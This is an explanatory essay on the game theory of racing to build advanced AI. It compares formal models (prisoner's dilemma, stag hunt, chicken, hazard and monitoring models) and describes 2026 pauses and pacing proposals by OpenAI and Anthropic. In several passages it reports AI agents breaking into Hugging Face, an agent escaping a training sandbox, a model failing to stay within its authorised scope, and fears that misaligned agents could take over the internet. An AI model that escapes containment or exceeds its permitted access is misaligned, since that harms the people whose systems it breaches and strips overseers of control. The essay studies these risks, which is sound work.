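Companies could agree in advance to a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds, in a separate model, that such a promise can leave both companies and society better off, even if the companies make it after the race has begun. Companies in that model are also unlikely to want to back out as they learn more about their rivals. These results don't establish whether a government would keep a promise to share military dominance.

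Tan also considers monitoring. If a state can be sure that its rival is years from deployment, it can wait until deployment is worthwhile. But through monitoring it would also learn when its rival was about to deploy, and could then rush to deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Whether the winner takes everything

Tan's results depend heavily on his assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower gets 20% instead, the deployment threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to about 21. But coming second could be worse than getting nothing. If a state would also lose independence it values at 10 whenever its rival's AGI was safe, the threshold would fall to 2.5.

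The AI market of 2026 doesn't look like a winner-take-all contest. The lead changes every few weeks, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting far behind. Choi and colleagues found that if going first brings little advantage, a company may prefer to let a rival test the market. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether even a state that won the race could completely dominate other states.

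A hard takeoff would make Tan's assumption more plausible, since a lead of a few weeks could grow into a very large gap in capability. But nobody has observed a hard takeoff, so today's market is only weak evidence against his assumption. In Tan's model, the racers' expectations drive the race. If officials in both countries believe that second place means subjugation, they will behave as he predicts, even if the winner would gain only a few months' advantage.

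### What a month of delay is worth

Being first could give a developer an advantage, but not a decisive one. The economist Li Gan makes this assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and that share stays fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe in any developer's system destroys every developer's final payoff.

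Gan adds up each month's danger into a cumulative hazard, where a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers that total. Delay gives safety research more time but also keeps dangerous AI in use for longer, so the value could be negative, though it is positive in Gan's main scenario.

A developer deciding whether to slow down compares what it would gain and lose from another month:

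- **Gain:** Each of N developers causes one Nth of the industry's hazard. If only one of them takes an extra month, the total hazard falls by the value of a month divided by N.
- **Loss from waiting:** Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- **Loss from falling behind:** Its chance of winning the prize drops, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

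It stops slowing down when the gain equals the two losses. Multiplying both sides by N gives:

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so nobody falls behind and the group counts the whole reduction in hazard. It accepts another month of delay whenever that month would lower the cumulative hazard by more than r. A month that would lower it by 5% is therefore worth 20 times the group's loss from waiting, but a developer acting alone would refuse it because 5% is below 8.3%.

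The prize is far from winner-takes-all at this value of κ. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. That is enough to produce a fast race in Gan's scenario:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
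| Three developers, head start brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that developers would spend the 50% he assumed. The model's result is the comparison with the other rows. Under Gan's payoff formula, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high with a common rule as in the race. This supports the claim that the race harms developers, when the baseline is "slower together". Like the model by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan's assigns no value to a world without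 AGI, so it can't test the claim against the "never built" baseline.

The common rule in the third row is close to a complete stop. Developers reach the end only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than the entire starting amount. Developers might not keep buying chips at that rate if they could barely use them for research. The row with a 12-month limit on the delay is easier to imagine, and its chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

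Removing the prize for a head start closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is done first, but only the last 39% if developers already count all the hazard that their own research creates. The average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it causes will accept three times as much danger for the same prize.

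Gan also tries a scenario in which the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule lowers to about 4%. A racing developer will delay only if each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 1.7%. That is about seven times the reduction the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the main scenario. Averaged over the two orders, the prize explains 44% of the gap, so the explanation is less one-sided than in the main scenario. The race is still faster than the developers would choose together.

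### More developers, open findings and one careful developer

Adding developers makes the race faster in Gan's main scenario. With two developers, the threshold for accepting a month of delay is 5%, they use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the threshold is 10.6%, they use the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If every new developer adds its own hazard, each may use less of its computing power for research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, from one developer to five.

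In the model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. None could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer improve a developer's odds of winning. Each developer would also have to consider the full danger, because its research would advance everyone's AI.

Real publication would fall well short of that. If findings came out four months late, the developer that made them would still improve its odds against a rival by about 35% at Gan's value of κ. Developers could also keep their best work private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use whatever the developers published. Gan also treats catastrophe as a failure of alignment, so the model doesn't count the risk that someone deliberately uses published findings to cause harm.

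A single developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the careful developer lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, a large benefit to the world. But it finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Under Gan's payoff formula, its own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. A selfish developer would therefore choose not to be careful and would prefer that a rival take the care instead.

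Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a careful company's example. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the number of developers and the value of the prize. With two developers, the rival always slows down a little. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times as valuable as what each developer gets merely for surviving. With four, it has to be more than eight times as valuable. Below these thresholds, the others speed up. In the main scenario, the prize is exactly three times as valuable, so with three developers a small act of restraint doesn't change the others' pace.

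Extra safety work helps, but faster racing offsets some of the benefit. If all three developers raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Gan therefore expects the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

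### Why the numbers are least reliable for a hard takeoff

Gan's paper is a single-author working paper. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and that he then checked the results himself. The inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements of any developer. Gan fits κ to an assumed racing speed, so the 8.3% isn't independent evidence that developers are racing that fast. Unlike the developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, those in Gan's model can't change course when they see a rival slow down or an accident happen.

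If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes developers settle on using half their computing power for research. A shorter takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month with dangerous AI in use is riskier and slowing down helps less. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals use 50% does better by either almost stopping or racing as fast as it can than by also using 50%.

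Even the main scenario's 18-month takeoff is too slow to count as hard, so the headline results describe a more gradual one. If κ stays at 0.075, developers facing a nine-month takeoff spend 95% of their computing power on research and finish in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. This suggests the race would speed up as the takeoff got shorter, but it relies on the untested assumption that a month's head start would be worth no more in a hard takeoff than in a gradual one.

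## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: when joint restraint is stable

A common rule would leave developers better off in most of these models, but somebody has to enforce it if each developer would gain by breaking it. Enforcement matters much less if each developer would rather hold back when its rivals do.

Some developers say this is their position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Saying this on a stage does not commit them to anything, so the payoffs are better evidence of their position than the statements.

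### The case for racing whatever the rival does

The race is usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The two developers who hurried and got 2 each, instead of the 6 they would have got by going slow together, were in this position. Promising to go slow wouldn't have helped them, because each would have gained by breaking the promise.

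Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that feared superintelligence would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. "Breakout", a dash for superintelligence despite the treaty, would be too tempting, and each side would fear that the other was about to try it.

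His plan to use part of a lead for safety therefore works only if the lead is large. With a two-month lead, the United States and its allies would almost certainly rush ahead, while a two-year lead would allow a six-month stop in the middle of a takeoff. If the American lead is about six months, as some estimates suggest, such a stop would use up all of it.

He argues against a treaty because each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear being cheated. If each side could be sure the other would comply, the fear would disappear, but the temptation that makes a prisoner's dilemma would remain.

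Hunter Ash, another opponent of a treaty, argues that the nuclear comparison fails because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. If one side breaks a nuclear truce, the other can retaliate, but a country that kept its promise has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an aligned superintelligence. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

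### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, replies to both men with a simple model. Two sides can each race or pause. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins with an aligned superintelligence, it gets W and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, and then both sides get −D. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning.

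With W = 1 and D = 9, one side's expected payoffs are:

| What happens | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses while the rival races | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives 0.50 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −0.45 instead of −1.40 if the rival races. At 20%, racing is still better if the rival races, but if the rival pauses, racing now gives −1 and pausing gives 0.

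The second game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. If one hunter expects the other to hunt a rabbit, he should hunt a rabbit too, but both would rather have the stag. In the AI race, this game has two Nash equilibria: both sides pause, or both race.

The switch comes when racing alone is worth the same as a joint pause:

(1 − q)W = qD, so q = W / (W + D)

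With W = 1 and D = 9, the switch is at 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the switch is at 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. The post calls a ratio of 9 conservative, since catastrophe would mean permanent loss of human control and probably extinction.

The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, because a side doesn't lose to its rival when it races alone or when both pause. A worse defeat therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make pausing riskier. At q = 20%, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If defeat were five times as bad as victory is good, that threshold would rise to about 71%. Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about how terrible defeat would be, so it supports demanding very strong assurance more than it supports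 concluding that no treaty could hold.

The model treats the winner's gain as the loser's loss, so it leaves out benefits that both sides would share, such as cures for diseases. Suppose any aligned superintelligence gives each side an extra 2, whoever builds it. The risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt then rises from 10% to 25%. Below a risk of about 18%, both sides prefer a joint race to a permanent joint pause, which is called deadlock. Someone who expects great benefits from AI can thus accept the post's logic and still reject a pause at a risk of 15%.

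People don't always settle on restraint when it is stable. The online race run by Fernández Domingos and Han would be a stag hunt at maximum risks above about 50% if each player had to choose SAFE or UNSAFE once for the whole race. At a maximum risk of 90%, SAFE would then be the better choice even if the rival had only a 5% chance of choosing it. Participants still chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, but they could change their choice every round, so the comparison isn't exact.

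### When a second racer adds danger

The risk may depend on whether one side races or both do. A side has more time for tests if its rival has paused, while two sides racing each other may both skip them. In an invented extension of the post's model, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one side races and 20% if both do, with W = 1 and D = 9 as before. Racing alone gives 0.50 and a joint pause gives 0, so each side prefers to race if its rival pauses. If the rival races, joining in gives −1.80 and pausing gives −1.40, so each side prefers to pause.

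This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each side prefers to yield if the other won't. Neither a joint pause nor a joint race is stable. In the stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way, so each side has a reason to look too committed to stop. If both do this and neither gives way, both get their worst outcome.

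The table shows how the two risks determine the game, again with W = 1 and D = 9.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | Race | Pause | Chicken |
| 20% | 20% | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 35% | Pause | Pause | Harmony |

In chicken and harmony, a side can have a selfish reason to stop alone, because its own participation adds a lot of danger. The post assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no danger. Its author says in a comment below the post that harmony becomes possible if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose each side's AI has the same independent chance q of escaping control, and an escaped AI is just as destructive if its builder came second. If D is nine times W, pausing is the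 best choice whatever the rival does once q exceeds about 11%. That threshold rises to about 22% if an escaped second AI would cause a catastrophe only half the time, perhaps because the winner's aligned AI could often stop it.

An executive who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is probably thinking of the race as it is, with several developers in a hurry. But whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the risk from racing alone while everyone else pauses, which the same executive may think is much lower.

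### A leader and a laggard

The two sides in the post are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state either pauses or races. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. Loss of control is worth −C to both states. If W = 1, the loser gets nothing, and the post's example with D = 9 corresponds to C = 4.

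Roussel and colleagues describe four situations, which they call worlds:

- **Preemption:** Both states race, because each fears the other's advantage more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** This is the stag hunt, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, but the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause, and no other outcome is stable.

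The table uses their formulas with W = 1 and fairly low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). It shows the size of the lead as the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
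| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Two equal states are certain to pause only if they consider a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state has a moderate lead, about half that ratio is enough, because the leader will probably win anyway and has less reason to take risks. But the lead also widens the range in which both states race, because it tempts the state that is behind to race.

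Suppose C = 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides paused. The laggard would then have a 12% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%. The risk of losing control lowers the average value of a win to 0.55, so racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard. Even knowing that the laggard will race, the leader prefers to pause, because pausing is worth 0.51 to it and racing 0.45. Pausing gives the leader a larger chance of defeat than racing would, but it avoids adding the risk of losing control of its own AI.

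The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that players who were behind took more risks, which would fit this account. If C rises to 4, the laggard does better by pausing too. A leader can therefore get a laggard to pause by convincing it that the danger is real, as well as by threatening it or pulling further ahead.

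A smaller winner's advantage also helps. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the point at which two equal states will certainly pause drops from 8.9 to 5.9, and the point at which a joint pause becomes possible drops from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty has a similar effect. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, racing against an equal state that has paused raises the chance of winning to 68% instead of 82%, and the two points fall to 2.2 and 0.8.

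This variable measures how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability, so it has the same role as luck in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. The result therefore doesn't show how states would behave if they suspected that nobody could build superintelligence.

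A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Two states that both pause have the same chances of winning as two that both race, but the winner's AI is certain to be safe. A ban would deny the leader its expected victory, so the leader might be less willing to agree to one.

### When each side can watch the other

In all these tables, each side chooses once. A real developer can see a rival speed up and respond, which weakens the temptation to cheat. In the post's example at 5% risk, a side that broke a joint pause would get 0.50 if its rival never reacted, but −0.45 if the rival joined the race at once, which is worse than it would get by keeping to the pause.

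*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes this precise with a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. Suppose a company's profit grows by 100% a year when it develops at full speed, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces that growth by 80 points. Safety research advances at half of full speed, which is therefore the safe speed, and the companies discount future profits by 25% a year. Their profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the safe speed. These figures are invented and are continuous rates. The yearly hazard in the table is the rate at which disaster threatens once AI is ahead of what is safe.

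| Yearly hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 50% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 50% | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra growth from racing together. Below it, both companies earn more in expectation from a joint race, so neither wants a slowdown. The upper limit is higher because a leader gives up more growth by slowing down alone. If it drops to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing, it loses 50 points of growth a year, and the added safety lasts only until the rival catches up.

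In the middle range, the threat of a race can sustain the slowdown. Both companies keep to the safe speed, and if either exceeds it, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever both prefer pacing together to racing together, provided each sees immediately what the other is doing. They count only the profits a disaster would destroy, so companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would pace at lower levels of hazard.

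Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If a company's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the company can build a lead before its rival knows that the race has resumed. The rival's response then comes too late to take the lead away. With the same invented figures, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which the slowdown still holds:

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay before a rival finds out |
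|---|---|
| 12% | 4 months |
| 15% | 9 months |
| 20% | 18 months |
| 30% | 37 months |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even brief secrecy is enough to ruin it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from revealing internal progress early, for instance through outside evaluators working inside each company.

These delays would probably be far too long in a hard takeoff. This version of the model assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its developer releases it, but a hard takeoff could happen entirely inside a laboratory. The threat to resume racing also works only if the rival has time to carry it out. A company whose software was 100 times as good by the time anyone noticed would have little to fear from a rival's response.

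*Racing to Ruin* covers a different case, in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing AI further rather than from using what already exists. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point beyond which each would want to stop as soon as its rival had. At that point, each knows that the other would follow if it stopped, so neither has a reason to go on.

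That point may be later than the one the companies would choose together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if companies split the market evenly no matter what they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If better technology wins a larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

When news of a rival's decision travels slowly, racing until disaster strikes can also be stable, because a company that stops first keeps losing ground and remains in danger until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If the companies have little trust that their rival is rational, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

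At moderate trust, faster detection can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement to stop immediately breaks down. If detection is faster still, stopping becomes stable again.

### Whose beliefs count

Leaders act on their own estimate of the risk, whether or not it is accurate. The post argues that most heads of Western frontier companies already take the danger seriously enough to make the race a stag hunt. Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called the risk "not zero" and Hassabis has called it probably "non-negligible". If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good (D = 9W), the game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10%, and "not zero" could be well below that. The post's conclusion therefore depends on how bad these people think a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory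 would be, and none of them has given a figure.

If the two sides hold different beliefs, the more optimistic one determines whether both race. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, with W = 1 and D = 9. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a joint pause, but since the first will race, it expects −2.60 if it pauses and −1.80 if it races, so it races too. An American president who really believed that the danger was a "hoax" would have the same effect, however worried Beijing was. Two governments that both put the risk at 20% could still race if each thought the other put it at 5%. Evidence of danger therefore does more to prevent a race if each side knows that the other has seen and believes it.

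Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, which would move states towards a joint pause. They cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the White House's later promises to win the race suggest the opposite. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

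The public's views may differ from those of the people in charge. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in the post, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Leaders may also gain things their citizens won't. One reader points out that building superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replies that government leaders mostly don't think this way yet, but that the heads of AI companies might.

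Suppose that life extension, fame or power makes winning worth 5 to a leader and 1 to an ordinary citizen, while a catastrophe would cost each of them 9. The race then becomes a stag hunt for the leader when the risk of catastrophe reaches 36%, and for the citizen when it reaches 10%. At a risk of 20%, the citizen wants a joint pause that the leader would break. Roussel and colleagues mention a related conflict, in which a governing party facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. Treating a country as a single player leaves out both conflicts.

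Even when both sides want a pause, each has to know that the other is keeping to it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that proposes an international treaty, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Tan warned that monitoring might also become destabilising near the end if it showed one side that the other was about to break out.

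A joint pause can also become less stable as it makes AI safer. If safety research during the pause lowers the risk from 20% to 9%, racing alone becomes worth 0.10 in the post's example, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would then expect to lose 0.81 in a joint race. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect a pause to last only until a state would gain more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. The two sides would therefore need to agree, while both still preferred the pause, on how to resume development together.

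## What happens when one developer or country slows down

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without any promise that their rivals would do the same. Their pauses offer some evidence of what a developer loses by stopping alone and whether others follow.

### Developers that stopped alone

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos off the general market from February to June, having called it too dangerous for the public. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company. His estimate implies that rivals kept advancing during the wait.

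OpenAI has paused training after accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. Then, in September, an agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment for training and tests), and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

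In a November post for OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release caused a combined delay of weeks to months. OpenAI also lost business on OpenRouter that autumn, but prices and rival products changed too, so the loss doesn't measure the pause's competitive effect.

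On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The typical leader stays in first place for only seven weeks.

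Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, with more than 100 others to follow, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. The slowdown is only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had released two new frontier models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

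Google shows no sign of slowing down in response to either company. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Releases reflect earlier training, so Google could have slowed its training without outsiders noticing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the month OpenAI paused.

These events fit Gan's result that one careful developer lowers the risk but gives up much of its chance of winning. They don't show that a few weeks' delay is ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems, which gave the company its own reasons to stop. Nine months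 after dropping its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic delayed its training run anyway, so it showed restraint without the pledge. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if a leading developer stopped alone for a year.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI able to build its own successors could make loss of control more likely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree.

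The next month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter asking governments to pace frontier development, though the letter itself did not stop any work. The AI researcher Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found empirical support for one of the letter's main concerns, rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. In one project described in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is striking, but it comes from a single problem and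 a comparison with only two people.

On 12 September, Amodei himself made the case for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had current models to study. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then.

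He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

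Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators. The administration had already rejected the idea of slowing down. Axios reported that Bessent said that month, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." Support for pacing in principle didn't stop new products even at Anthropic, which proposed it and released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

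On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published separate plans for rules that would apply to all frontier developers. Amodei's, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a set of five principles for American law:

- **Risk assessment:** Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- **Testing:** The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release or further training.
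- **Evaluators:** Outsiders would work inside each frontier developer.
- **A waiting period:** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Thresholds:** Regulators could block a model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards.

Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, believes developers can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that this leaves it unclear whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone.

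Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gives to the correct next word)

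The typical probability here is a geometric average, and real models predict pieces of words as well as whole ones. A model that always gives the correct word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a better perplexity of 5. A developer can measure this without releasing the model, but comparisons are fair only if everyone uses the same text and no model has seen it in training. Perplexity is also little help in predicting whether an agent will stay in its sandbox. Altman and Brockman would therefore use other tests too, and base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

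Their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and that policymakers would adopt a flawed version unless somebody worked out a better one first.

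### Whether the United States could slow down and stay ahead

Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the United States can risk slowing down because its main advantage is computing power. He estimates that it has about nine times as much as China and considers this more important than a lead of a few months in research. Companies could, for example, cap the computing power they use for frontier research but continue to deploy AI.

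He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so this might make the American developer 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed does follow a square root, the American developer could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its own computing power. With 57%, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the other 43% for safety and security.

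The American advantage in deployment could be larger than its advantage in total computing power. With China's total set at 1 and the United States' at 9, if China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 left for running AI workers and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. But competing companies repeat each other's work. If four American developers each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

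Parrack adds that a steadier pace may slow companies only a little if it prevents accidents, which have already delayed OpenAI. It would also give companies time to secure their models, since a lead is of little use if others can steal them.

He considers three objections, and his own figures help to show how serious each one is.

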